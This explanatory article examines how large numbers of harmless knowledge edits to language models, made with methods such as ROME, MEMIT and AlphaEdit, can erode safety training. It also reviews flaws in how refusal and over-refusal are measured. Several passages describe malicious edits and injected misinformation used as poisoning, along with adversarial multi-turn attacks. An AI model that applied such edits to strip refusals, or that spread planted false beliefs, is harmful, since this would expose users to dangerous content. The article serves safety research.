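# How harmless knowledge edits can weaken a language model's safety training

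## What a knowledge edit changes, and what safety alignment is

Knowledge editing changes individual facts in a language model by directly altering its weights (the numbers it learned in training), without training it again. Facts go out of date all the time, and retraining is slow and expensive. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) reports that one training run of Meta's LLaMA model took 21 days on 2,048 processors and cost over $2.4 million. An edit takes seconds or minutes. Ideally, it would change one answer and leave the rest of the model alone, but several studies have found that making hundreds or thousands of edits with harmless content can also make a model comply with harmful requests more often.

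### The edit

Researchers in this field write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. The triple (Apple, chief executive, Tim Cook) was true until 1 September 2026, when John Ternus took over, according to ABC News' *Apple's new CEO, John Ternus, takes over from Tim Cook* (2026). A model whose training ended before then will still name Cook. A knowledge edit replaces that triple with (Apple, chief executive, John Ternus). In general, an edit replaces (s, r, o) with (s, r, o\*), changing only the object.

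Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, count editing as successful only if the edited model returns the new object for every fact on the list of edits and the old object for every other fact. The second condition is much harder to check, since no one can list every other fact. Edits also work in only one direction. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, note that "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate treatment, so a model that names Ternus when asked about Apple may still link Cook to Apple when asked about Cook.

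Single editing writes one fact per update, and batch editing writes many. Sequential editing applies updates, single or batch, one after another to the same model. Li and colleagues write this as M_t = E(M_{t−1}, S_t), where the editing operation E takes the model left by the previous update and the next set of facts, S_t, and produces the next model. A thousand facts could be edited as one batch, as ten batches of a hundred, or as a thousand single edits. The resulting models may differ, because an error left by an early update carries into every later one. Researchers usually restored the original weights after testing each edit, which hid this problem for some time.

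### Keys and values

Most of the edits in the safety studies use locate-then-edit methods, which rely on an assumption about where a model stores facts. A transformer, the standard design for language models, consists of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between the words of the text, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. The feed-forward block contains two weight matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treat the second matrix, W, as a lookup table that takes a key vector k and returns a value vector v = Wk.

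In the version described in *SAME* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the key encodes the subject and relation, and the value encodes the object. For the Apple fact, k stands for "Apple, chief executive" and v pushes the model towards "Tim Cook". Editing the fact means changing W so that the same k produces a v that pushes the model towards "John Ternus".

The original papers divide information between the key and the value a little differently. They take the key from the last word-piece of the subject's name, often before the relation has appeared in the sentence, so the key encodes only the subject and the value carries what the model recalls about it. If the same key is used for everything about Apple, changing its value could disturb other answers about Apple too. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the method that Meng and colleagues introduced along with this key-value picture, therefore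 penalizes changes to the model's continuations of "Apple is a".

The evidence for the key-value picture comes from causal tracing. The experimenters ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on a thousand factual statements. They added noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and then restored one internal state at a time to see which ones raised it again. The best single state, in the middle layers at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that position the feed-forward blocks contributed far more than attention did (a peak of 6.6 points against 1.6). So the middle feed-forward layers matter for recalling facts, but they may also do other things, and the key-value picture doesn't cover where refusals or other trained behaviour might be located.

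### The MEMIT update

ROME inserts a single fact and requires the new key to produce exactly the new value. MEMIT, the method of *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, minimises squared error instead. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies this as the main difference between the two objectives. The looser condition gives a formula that can handle many facts at once.

MEMIT looks for a new matrix that makes two sums of squared errors small together. One sum runs over the associations already in the layer and the other over the new facts. If the old weights were already the best fit to the old associations, a few lines of algebra give the change to add to W:

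Δ = R Kᵀ(C + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

K holds the keys of the new facts, one per column. R is the residual, the gap between the values the editor wants for those keys and the values the old weights produce. C summarises the keys already in use. Nobody can recover the keys a model stored in training, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of text. They run the text through the layer, average the products kkᵀ and multiply by a constant, typically 15,000, that sets how much weight old associations get relative to new ones. For the same statistic in ROME, they sampled Wikipedia.

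A simple case shows how the terms trade off. Suppose there is one new fact, its key k has length one, and C is a number c times the identity matrix. The formula then reduces to Δ = R kᵀ/(c + 1). For the new fact, the update closes 1/(c + 1) of the gap, which is all of it when c is 0 and half when c is 1. For any other input, with key k′, the layer's output changes by R(k · k′)/(c + 1). This change is proportional to the overlap between the two keys, whatever the input's subject, and is zero when the keys are at right angles. In a real model C differs by direction, which steers the update away from the directions that the sampled text uses most. C is thus the only term that protects existing behaviour, and it does so only to the extent that the sampled text exercises that behaviour.

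MEMIT first uses gradient descent to find the target values for the formula. It adjusts the model's internal state at the end of the subject's name until the new object becomes the likely continuation, with random text in front of the prompt so that the result holds in different contexts. It then spreads the required change over several layers (the third to the eighth in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights). Because a change in one layer alters the input to the next, it recomputes the internal states after each layer's update. AlphaEdit, a later method in the same family, adds null-space projection, which restricts the weight change to directions that leave a chosen set of inputs unaffected.

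### Other ways to change an answer

MEND (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021, *Fast Model Editing at Scale*) trains small auxiliary networks to turn the weight change that ordinary fine-tuning would make for one correction into a more targeted one. KN changes the weights attached to individual neurons. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) identified about four of these neurons per fact in the older model BERT and altered their weights in what it describes as preliminary studies.

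Two methods keep their edits in an external memory. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduced SERAC, which stores each edit as text and uses a classifier to decide whether a stored edit applies to a new question. If one does, SERAC sends the question to a second, smaller model. GRACE, by Hartvigsen and colleagues, attaches a codebook to one layer and substitutes a stored output whenever the layer's input is close enough to a saved key. Neither method changes the original weights, so neither can damage safety through weight changes as the MEMIT formula can.

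LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that appears in this literature mainly as a comparison. It freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank matrices added to each layer (*LoRA*, 2021). Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Position* that changing a fact takes hundreds of examples with LoRA but only one with ROME, MEMIT or MEND.

### How researchers test an edit

Suppose an editor changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to baseball, the running example in the MEMIT paper. Edit success, also called efficacy or reliability, measures whether the model now completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "baseball". Generalization measures whether it also gives the new answer when the prompt is reworded, as in "What is Michael Jordan's sport?" Specificity, or locality, measures whether the model's answers about related facts are unchanged, such as that Kobe Bryant plays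 basketball.

Nearly all of this testing uses two sets of edits. The first, ZsRE, comes from *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (Levy, Seo and colleagues, 2017), which treated extracting facts from text as answering questions. Editing researchers later adopted its questions and answers. Meng and colleagues built the second, CounterFact, specifically for editing, with 21,919 records. They made its facts false on purpose because earlier tests often used facts to which the model already assigned a high probability, which made the edits too easy. One CounterFact edit moves the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris, and another changes Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine.

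The tests are scored more leniently than their names suggest. On CounterFact, an edit succeeds if the model gives the new object a higher probability than the true one, even if the model would generate a third answer. On ZsRE, the specificity test uses a randomly chosen unrelated fact. Meng and colleagues warn that this is not a sensitive measure of damage, because damage is most likely among neighbouring subjects.

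A broken model can also score well. In the MEMIT experiments, plain fine-tuning on 10,000 CounterFact edits reached 99.4 percent edit success and 77 percent generalization on GPT-J. Specificity fell from 83.5 to 46.9, but Meng and colleagues used a separate measure of repetitiveness to show that the model had failed completely at generating text. The three standard tests are even less informative about safety, because none includes a harmful question. Every prompt concerns who plays what, where a building stands or who works in which field, so a model could lose every refusal it had learned and still get a perfect score.

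### Safety alignment and refusal

Safety alignment is training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, such as a request for instructions to make a weapon, and avoid harmful conduct. Youssef and colleagues observe that a model that follows instructions well will also follow malicious ones. Developers therefore put their models through extensive safety training before release. This usually means further training on examples of suitable answers and on people's judgements of which of two answers is better.

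Safety training adjusts the model's weights, and refusals are not stored in a separate part of the model that an editor could leave alone. Alignment is also incomplete before any editing. Wang and colleagues put malicious questions to two small unedited open models, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 12.3 percent of them and Qwen3-4B-Instruct to 9.7 percent. This share is called the attack success rate, and damage from editing appears as a rise above these starting values.

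An edit counts as benign if its content is harmless, whether or not it is true. Wang and colleagues use CounterFact and ZsRE as their benign sets and contrast them with malicious edits, such as one that teaches a model to answer "Yes" to "Are you a racist?". Every CounterFact edit is false, including one that moves the Space Needle to Paris, but that edit is still benign in this sense. Some false edits can be harmful, though. Youssef and colleagues cite "Boiled garlic water cures COVID-19" as an example of injected misinformation, which looks as innocent as any CounterFact entry but could hurt someone.

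Because CounterFact edits are false, a study that makes a thousand of them both alters the model's weights a thousand times and adds a thousand statements that contradict what the model learned before. If safety then declines, either change could be responsible. The ZsRE edits in the MEMIT paper are true, so comparing them with CounterFact edits could in principle help separate the two causes, though the two sets also differ in other ways.

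### Four accounts of the damage

Editing may weaken safety because it damages the whole model. Li and colleagues found that editing lowers a model's abilities about equally, and that after 10,000 sequential edits the models they tested answered any input with an empty string or random characters. If so, refusal declines along with the model's other abilities, and the loss of safety needs no separate explanation.

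Alternatively, edits may disturb internal features that refusal depends on while leaving general ability intact. The MEMIT formula gives some reason to expect this, since its protection covers only text like that in its Wikipedia sample, which presumably contains few harmful requests and even fewer refusals. Wang and colleagues saw unsafe answers become more common as harmless edits accumulated, and they designed their method, SAME, to protect safety features explicitly.

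Another possible cause is the content of the edit. Training a model to assert statements that conflict with the rest of its training might itself misalign the model, because the habit of making false assertions could spread to unrelated behavior. If so, true edits should do less harm than false ones that change the weights by the same amount.

Li and colleagues found that most editing methods leave a model's general abilities intact for a few dozen edits, and that a few methods do so for far more. This gives some support to the remaining explanation, which is that a good method at modest scale is safe enough and the alarming results come from poor methods or from more edits than most people would ever need. But the same study found some loss of safety within those few dozen edits, so intact general abilities don't by themselves show that an edited model is safe.

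## How safety is measured after editing

The standard editing tests can't show whether a model has become less safe, so researchers use separate safety tests, which differ considerably from one another in what they measure. In some, researchers ask the model harmful questions and grade its answers. The 2024 work instead used tests of truthfulness and hate speech recognition. A model broken by too many edits can score as safer than before on any of these tests.

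### Attack success rate

To measure the attack success rate (ASR), a classifier labels each answer to a fixed list of harmful questions as safe or unsafe. Wang and colleagues took their classifier from *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (2024), which used editing to make models less harmful. According to *Adaptive Detoxification* (2025), the classifier is RoBERTa-large, an older and much smaller language model, fine-tuned on answers that people had labelled.

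A simpler alternative is to search each answer for phrases such as "I can't help with that", but this can overcount or undercount refusals. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that phrase matching gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8 percent, against a judged rate of 20.9 percent, because the model often opens with a refusal and then answers. Phrase matching gave Anthropic's Opus 5 a rate of only 7.0 percent, against a judged rate of 11.5 percent, because that model declines in a conversational way. Edited models can also refuse and then answer. When Wang and colleagues asked an edited Llama-3-8B about creating fake identities, it declined and then offered general guidance.

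The choice of judge can change which model looks safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals) with success rates of 24 percent against Claude Haiku and 40 percent against Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64 and 36 percent. Rates from two editing papers are therefore hard to compare unless both used the same judge.

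If a classifier made errors equally often before and after editing, they would largely cancel in a comparison within one paper. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that it does. The paper collected human labels for 6,642 answers from four open models and found that four established safety judges did only slightly better than chance. Accuracy also varied with the model being judged. On answers to plain harmful questions, one judge's accuracy ranged from 45 percent for Llama-3.1-8B to 58 percent for Gemma-27B. These figures are lower than ordinary use would produce, because the labellers saw only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged, which removed the easy cases. The study included no edited models, but a heavily edited model often writes strangely, and a classifier that was not trained on such text could easily misjudge it.

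### Harmful score

ASR counts a half-hearted answer the same as a detailed plan. The harmful score is the average of GPT-5's grades for the severity of each answer, based on written criteria. A lower score is safer. In Wang and colleagues' main results, the scores range from 1.35 to 4.35, with unedited Qwen3-4B at 1.38 and unedited Llama-3-8B at 1.68.

To check GPT-5's grading, three people used the same criteria to grade Qwen3-4B's answers to 100 randomly chosen harmful questions after ZsRE edits by four methods. One of these methods was NSE, another locate-then-edit method.

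| Editing method | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSE | 1.98 | 1.91 | 2.15 | 2.02 |
| MEMIT | 1.99 | 1.73 | 1.89 | 2.09 |
| AlphaEdit | 2.74 | 3.05 | 3.06 | 2.91 |
| SAME | 1.55 | 1.05 | 1.29 | 1.57 |

GPT-5 and the three human graders all rated AlphaEdit highest and SAME lowest, so GPT-5 seems reliable for large differences. But it graded MEMIT and SAME more harshly than any of the people did, and the people differed by half a point on SAME. The comparison covers only averages, and two graders can reach the same average while disagreeing about most of the individual answers.

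The check provides little evidence about harmless edits. AlphaEdit's score of 2.91 is close to the 2.94 it received elsewhere in the paper when a fifth of the edits were malicious, so the check probably used models edited with that mix. With only harmless ZsRE edits, the four methods' averages on Qwen3-4B ranged from 1.35 to 1.48, and differences that small are well within the disagreement among the annotators.

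*SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, reports a fuller check of its own judge. Annotators labelled 500 answers without knowing which model had written them or what the judge had decided. They agreed with the judge on 90.8 percent, and Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was 0.811. The judge flagged 43 answers that the annotators considered safe (14 percent of the safe answers) and missed only 3 that they considered unsafe. That 14 percent is higher than the ASR of either unedited model in the SAME paper, so a judge with this error rate would be nearly useless for detecting a rise of a few points in ASR.

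Wang and colleagues also ran a multi-turn test, since a model that refuses a single question may still comply in a longer conversation. A second language model played an adversary and talked to the edited model for up to ten rounds, and a judge model decided whether the replies broke safety guidelines. They ran 82 conversations for each editing method, covering code execution, misinformation, fairness and bias, but tested only models where some of the edits were malicious. When a fifth of the edits were malicious, the adversary succeeded against the MEMIT-edited model in 17 of the 82 conversations. They report no result for an unedited model, so we can't tell how many of those 17 attacks would have worked before any editing.

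### TruthfulQA and ToxiGen

In 2024, Li and colleagues measured safety with two existing benchmarks. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and the model has to choose the true answer over the false ones. ToxiGen consists of machine-written statements about minority groups, and the model has to classify each as hateful or not. In both tests, the scoring software compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options and counts the most probable as its answer, so the model doesn't write a response.

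Neither benchmark includes harmful requests, so neither tests whether a model refuses them. A model could identify every hateful statement in ToxiGen and still write new ones when asked.

Some of these models also scored so low before editing that the tests could show little damage. Unedited Llama2-7B scored 0.2521 on TruthfulQA, and versions that produced gibberish after KN editing scored around 0.235, a difference of about 14 questions. On ToxiGen, the unedited model scored 0.4284, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

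Li and colleagues conclude that even dozens of edits can compromise safety. At 20 edits, the largest fall on ToxiGen was for Llama2-7B-chat edited with ROME, from 0.5177 to 0.4871. The scores fit a test of 817 items, which would have a sampling error of about 3.4 points either way, so this 3.1-point fall could be chance. ROME's falls on TruthfulQA at 50 edits are larger, but by then the chat model's MMLU score had dropped from 0.45 to 0.27. That drop is evidence of general damage and does not show whether the model would have refused a harmful request.

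### How a broken model can look safe

Li and colleagues give about a hundred ToxiGen scores for edited models, and sixteen of them are exactly 0.4333 or 0.5667. The two numbers add up to 1, as they would if a broken model gave every item the same label. If one label is correct for 43.33 percent of the items, always picking it scores 0.4333 and always picking the other scores 0.5667. Llama2-7B edited with KN scored 0.4333 after 10 edits, 0.5667 after 50 and 100, and 0.4333 again after 500, while its MMLU score was zero throughout. The model may only have switched from one label to the other and back, but its ToxiGen scores would suggest that its safety improved greatly and then relapsed.

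ROME's results are easier to misread because the scores look ordinary. After 100 edits, Llama2-7B's ToxiGen score had risen from 0.4284 to 0.4982 and its TruthfulQA score from 0.2521 to 0.2729, but its MMLU score had fallen from 0.4587 to 0.0007. Guessing among MMLU's four options would give about 0.25, so the model had practically stopped producing recognisable answers. The MMLU score could fall this far because the model had to write out its answer in this study, and random characters earn nothing. ToxiGen compares two probabilities, one of which is almost always higher, so even a destroyed model gets roughly half the items right. Li and colleagues suspected that many scores improved at 100 edits because the model had been disrupted.

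The row for PMET, a relative of MEMIT, seems to contradict this explanation, because at 100 edits it has the same two safety scores as ROME but an intact MMLU score. This is probably a copying error, since PMET's safety scores for Llama2-7B match ROME's almost digit for digit at every step up to 100 edits.

ASR has the same weakness, since an empty answer counts as safe. When Wang and colleagues raised the malicious share of AlphaEdit's CounterFact edits on Qwen3-4B from 20 to 50 percent, ASR fell from 53.6 to 31.0 percent. They attribute the fall to lost general ability, which made the model more likely to give vague answers that counted as safe. They suggest a similar reason for a smaller dip late in a run of harmless edits. They reported no ASR for models that collapsed outright, which is the right way to handle such cases.

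Experimenters can tell refusal from inability by reading a model's answers. *LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about crime, does this for Gemma-2B, a small model with low harmfulness scores. The model refused outright in 62.9 to 92.4 percent of its answers, depending on the attack. When it did comply, its answers could be about as specific as those of larger models. Its low scores therefore came mainly from refusing. An editing study could likewise sort answers into refusals, harmful answers and nonsense.

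### Refusing harmless requests

A model's ASR can also fall because it refuses more requests of all kinds. Over-refusal means rejecting harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program. Wang and colleagues did not test for over-refusal, so some of their best results are ambiguous. After 3,500 harmless edits with SAME, Qwen3-4B's ASR was 5.8 percent, below the unedited model's 9.7 percent. The edited model may have become better at recognising harmful questions, or just more reluctant to answer.

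XSTest, a common test for over-refusal, has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) told its human raters to count an answer as a refusal if it seemed helpful but withheld the core information, or if it dwelt on risks instead of addressing the request.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, appear to be the only researchers to run XSTest on models with harmless edits. They applied up to 10,000 edits with AlphaEdit, testing the models after every thousand. Llama3-8B had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.84 before editing, between 0.70 and 0.79 for the first 4,000 edits, 0.84 again at 5,000, and 0.33 from 6,000 onwards. The F1 score alone doesn't show whether the early dip came from the model refusing safe prompts or answering unsafe ones.

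All four of their models ended at exactly 0.33, which looks like another single-label artefact. If they averaged F1 over the two classes and used equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, a model that always gave the same verdict would score two thirds on one class and zero on the other, for an average of 0.33. The same number appears repeatedly in their results on other two-way tasks. Suresh and Hariharan describe two of the models as almost perfectly stable after an initial drop. They suggest that this kind of ability may be less sensitive to editing than knowledge is, but it is more likely that the scores could not fall any further.

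Other ways of combining the two errors have similar problems. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) calculates an XSTest error rate as

(250/450) × share of safe prompts refused + (200/450) × share of unsafe prompts answered

Under this formula, a model that refuses everything has an error rate of 55.6 percent, and one that answers everything has an error rate of 44.4 percent. An edit that turned the first model into the second would count as an 11-point improvement. It is better to measure refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately, as *C-ΔΘ* (2026) does for a different kind of weight change. It reports how often a model refuses harmful requests and marks a method as unfit for deployment if the model also refuses more than 10 percent of harmless ones.

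The prompts also need to be hard enough. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* found that the classic over-refusal tests were close to saturated for the commercial models it examined, so these tests reveal few differences between models. On a harder set, it found that most of Opus 5's apparent over-refusal came from the provider's separate filter. The filter blocked 17.4 percent of prompts, and the model itself refused another 6.2 percent. An edited model should be tested without such a filter, because the filter could hide damage to the weights.

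### What a sound test reports

A sound test measures attack success rate (ASR), the refusal rate on harmless requests, and general ability on both the edited and the unedited model, and reports sampling errors for each. General ability needs its own test because the standard editing tests can miss its loss. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026) applied 1,000 sequential edits to each of five combinations of model and editing method. In three of them, MMLU accuracy fell to chance while edit success stayed at 1.00 and the specificity scores showed no sign of damage.

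None of the three editing studies with safety scores covers the whole list.

| Study | ASR | Refusal of harmless requests | General ability | Unedited baseline | Sampling error for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, except in the multi-turn test | No |
| Suresh and Hariharan | No, only a combined XSTest score | No, only a combined XSTest score | Yes | Yes | No |

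Sampling error matters because harmless edits often change ASR by only a few points. Wang and colleagues' percentages are consistent with a test of about 700 questions, so one point is about seven answers. The unedited Llama-3-8B's rate of 12.3 percent has a 95 percent margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.123 × 0.877 / 700), or about 2.4 points either way. Since the edited and unedited models presumably answer the same questions, a researcher could compare them more precisely by counting the questions on which the verdict changed.

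A different set of a thousand CounterFact edits, or the same edits in a different order, would produce a different model, perhaps with a noticeably different attack success rate. Li and colleagues used one fixed random seed so that every method received the same edits. This makes the comparison between methods fairer, but only repeated runs with different edits would show how much the results vary.

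## The view that safety falls because the whole model breaks down

The simplest explanation for a loss of safety is that editing damages everything a model does, including refusing. To refuse a harmful request, a model has to interpret it, detect the harm and write a suitable reply. All of this depends on the feed-forward layers that editing alters, since every word of a prompt passes through them.

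If this view is right, general ability and safety should fall at about the same number of edits, and an edited model that still does well on general tests should be about as safe as before. There is good evidence that enough edits destroy general ability, and researchers now understand fairly well how this happens, but the evidence that safety falls only when general ability does is much weaker.

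### General ability under repeated edits

Li and colleagues ran the first broad test in October 2024, editing eleven models: the base and chat versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, GPT2-XL, and six Pythia models with between 160 million and 12 billion weights. In most of their experiments, they made CounterFact edits one after another. At intervals they tested the models on MMLU, school arithmetic (GSM8K), common sense (CommonsenseQA) and several other benchmarks. The models all date from 2023 or earlier, so the exact counts may not hold for current ones.

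The results for the base version of Llama2-7B show how much depends on the method.

| Edits | ROME: MMLU | ROME: GSM8K | ROME: CommonsenseQA | MEMIT: MMLU | MEMIT: GSM8K | MEMIT: CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4587 | 0.1440 | 0.5921 | 0.4587 | 0.1440 | 0.5921 |
| 20 | 0.4415 | 0.1486 | 0.5627 | 0.4578 | 0.1440 | 0.5995 |
| 50 | 0.2701 | 0.0417 | 0.2031 | 0.4570 | 0.1509 | 0.5913 |
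| 100 | 0.0007 | 0.0159 | 0 | 0.4428 | 0.0986 | 0.5373 |
| 500 | not reported | not reported | not reported | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After 50 ROME edits, the model did little better than guessing, which would score 0.25 on MMLU and 0.20 on CommonsenseQA. It still wrote readable sentences. Asked to add up three months of downloads for a computer program, it explained its reasoning and answered 9, when the right answer was 366. With MEMIT, the model answered 306 after 50 edits and 126 after 100. Li and colleagues found empty or random output at 10,000 edits and call this the "muting effect", but in the table Llama2-7B appears to have already reached that point by 500 MEMIT edits.

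They also conclude that larger models resist editing better, but their ROME results for Pythia don't support this. After ten edits, the model with 1 billion weights still scored 0.2547 on MMLU, while the one with 12 billion had dropped to 0.0263. All the Pythia models scored close to chance before editing.

With ROME, safety scores fell at about the same point as general ability. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.3917 on TruthfulQA before editing, 0.3868 after 20 edits and 0.2644 after 50. Its MMLU scores at the same points were 0.5350, 0.5310 and 0.4115. Llama2-7B-chat's scores also fell after 50 edits, from 0.3023 to 0.2497 on TruthfulQA and from 0.4516 to 0.2700 on MMLU.

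However, the Llama MMLU figure may be a mistake. After ROME edits, the chat model's scores on general tests are nearly identical to the base model's (0.2700 against 0.2701 on MMLU at 50 edits). After a single edit, both models score 0.1531 on GSM8K, although the unedited chat model scored 0.2032. Some of the scores reported for the chat model probably belong to the base model, so the Mistral results are better evidence.

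### Why damage accumulates

*DeltaEdit* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) explains the accumulation by writing each single-fact update as the outer product of two vectors, Δ = αβᵀ. The activation vector β determines which inputs trigger the edit, and the influence vector α determines what the edit adds to the layer's output. For an input with key k, the edit adds (k · β)α, so it also changes the output for any unrelated input whose key overlaps with β.

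After many edits these small leaks add up to what Cao and colleagues call superimposed noise. For the fact changed in edit e, with key kₑ, they define it as

noiseₑ = ‖Σᵢ Δᵢkₑ‖² − ‖Δₑkₑ‖²

The first term is the squared size of the change all the edits together make to the output for this fact, and the second is the squared size of the change edit e makes alone. Multiplying out the first term gives products of the form (kₑ · βᵢ)(αᵢ · αⱼ)(βⱼ · kₑ). The noise therefore depends on how strongly the wrong inputs trigger each edit and how much the edits push in the same direction.

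The second factor can make a large difference. Suppose that 1,000 other edits each leak 1 percent of their effect into an unrelated prompt, and that their influence vectors are equally long. If the vectors are at right angles to one another, the combined disturbance is √1000 × 0.01, or about a third of one full edit. If they all point the same way, it is 1000 × 0.01, or ten full edits. Cao and colleagues found that noise did less harm with ZsRE than with CounterFact, which they attribute to the new objects in ZsRE being less alike.

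When Cao and colleagues edited GPT2-XL and Llama3-8B one fact at a time, edit success fell as the noise rose, and fell sharply once the noise passed a certain level. After 3,000 edits to GPT2-XL, the new object was the model's top answer for only 25.73 percent of MEMIT's edits. The figure was 85.93 percent for AlphaEdit, whose edits respond less to the wrong inputs, and 93.8 percent for the team's own method, DeltaEdit, which also steers new influence vectors away from earlier ones when the accumulated disturbance is high.

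These figures are for edited facts, but the same sum, Σ(k · βᵢ)αᵢ, gives the disturbance for any input, including a harmful request. Cao and colleagues did not measure it for harmful requests. If it also grows for those requests, refusals should eventually fail along with the model's other behavior.

This account also suggests why many small updates can do more harm than one large one. When MEMIT writes a batch, its formula includes all the new keys and can limit the interference between them. When it works sequentially, it reuses the same estimate C of existing associations each time and has no term for the facts it has already edited. *EAMET* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2025) used MEMIT to write 10,000 CounterFact facts into Llama3-8B in one batch, and the model gave the new object as its top answer 93.76 percent of the time. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge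 Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made the same number of edits to the same model in 100 rounds of 100. Edit success was only 62.3 percent, even with the more lenient standard CounterFact scoring, where choosing at random would give 50 percent. Editing in a single batch does not always work well, though, and the same batch experiment on Llama2-7B reached only 24.95 percent.

### Why the decline is sudden

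Zhang and colleagues looked for the parts of a weight matrix that general ability depends on most. They used singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W = Σᵢ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

Each piece measures how much of the input lies along the direction vᵢ, multiplies that amount by the singular value σᵢ, and adds the result to the output along uᵢ. The pieces with the largest singular values have the strongest effect.

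When Llama3-8B's feed-forward matrices were rebuilt from only their largest components, enough to account for 5 percent of the sum of all singular values, the model kept about 62.6 percent of its original performance on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. Adding random disturbances to the leading directions caused sharp losses, while disturbances of the same size in the weakest directions made little or no difference. General ability thus seems to be concentrated in a small part of each matrix that is also easily damaged.

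Next they made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama3-8B with MEMIT, in 20 rounds of 100. Edit success and GLUE scores were stable for about ten rounds, then fell quickly, and had almost completely collapsed by round 20. The leading directions rotated until they were nearly at right angles to where they had started. But one of the two measures, the overall similarity between the leading parts of the original and edited matrices, dropped sharply only after about round 15, when performance was already falling. Some of the distortion may therefore be a symptom of collapse.

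Better evidence comes from an intervention called REVIVE, which removes from each update every component that involves a leading direction on either the input or the output side. Without REVIVE, MEMIT brought Llama3-8B's GLUE performance close to zero after 3,000 edits, and AlphaEdit did so after 8,000. With it, the edited models kept an average of 86.34 percent of their performance after 10,000 edits.

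REVIVE also limits how much the weights grow, which makes this result harder to interpret. In one layer of GPT-J, 2,000 MEMIT edits raised the weights' L2 norm, a measure of their overall size, from about 106 to 5,590. By then the edits far outweighed what the model had learned in training. After 10,000 edits the norm was 20,947 with MEMIT alone and only 163 with REVIVE. REVIVE may preserve general ability because it protects the leading directions, or any constraint that kept the weights this small might work nearly as well. Shrinking MEMIT's updates to the same size without choosing directions would help to tell these explanations apart.

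### When a few edits are enough

Sometimes a single edit is enough to make a model collapse. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) traced ROME's sudden failures to individual "disabling edits". Each of these crippled the model even when it was the first edit to a fresh copy, and moved the weights about a thousand times further than an ordinary edit.

*Rebuilding ROME* (2024) attributes the collapse to the original implementation and reports that a corrected version made 5,000 sequential edits to GPT-J without collapse. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) also points to the original code, which mixed two versions of the subject's key, one computed with random text in front of the prompt and one without. For some subjects, the two differ greatly. Li and colleagues cite only the original ROME, so the steep decline in their ROME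 results between 20 and 100 edits could come from one or two disabling edits. This makes those results much weaker evidence for gradual damage.

Even a properly computed edit can do widespread damage if it conflicts with how a model organises related facts. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer on an artificial world of 2,048 entities arranged in rings, where each fact states which entity lies a few places away from another. The model's internal representations came to form a ring too. Nishi and colleagues then used ROME to change single facts. Accuracy on facts the edit was supposed to preserve fell by about 2 percentage points when the new answer was one place from the old one, by 67 points when it was two places away, and by about 75 points when it was three or four places away.

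They call the underlying distortion representation shattering. To measure it, they compare the distances between all pairs of entities before and after the edit:

R = ‖D_after − D_before‖ / ‖D_before‖

D is the table of pairwise distances between the entities' representations, so R is zero if none of these distances has changed. In a set of edits that corrected facts the model had learned wrongly, R was closely related to the loss of accuracy (r² = 0.905). These edits lowered recall by about 22 points on average, so an edit can do harm even when its content is true.

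A tiny model that knows nothing except rings is an extreme case, so Nishi and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B Instruct. They used MEMIT to make 36 edits, in batches of four, that changed the order of the months. For example, one edit changed the month eight months after January from September to August, July or June in different runs. As the false answers moved further from the true ones, scores on MMLU-Redux, a revised version of MMLU, gradually declined and the ring of months in the model's representations became more distorted. The number of edits was the same each time, so it is a poor measure of damage on its own. This is good evidence that shattering contributes to the loss, although Nishi and colleagues say they have no formal proof of causation.

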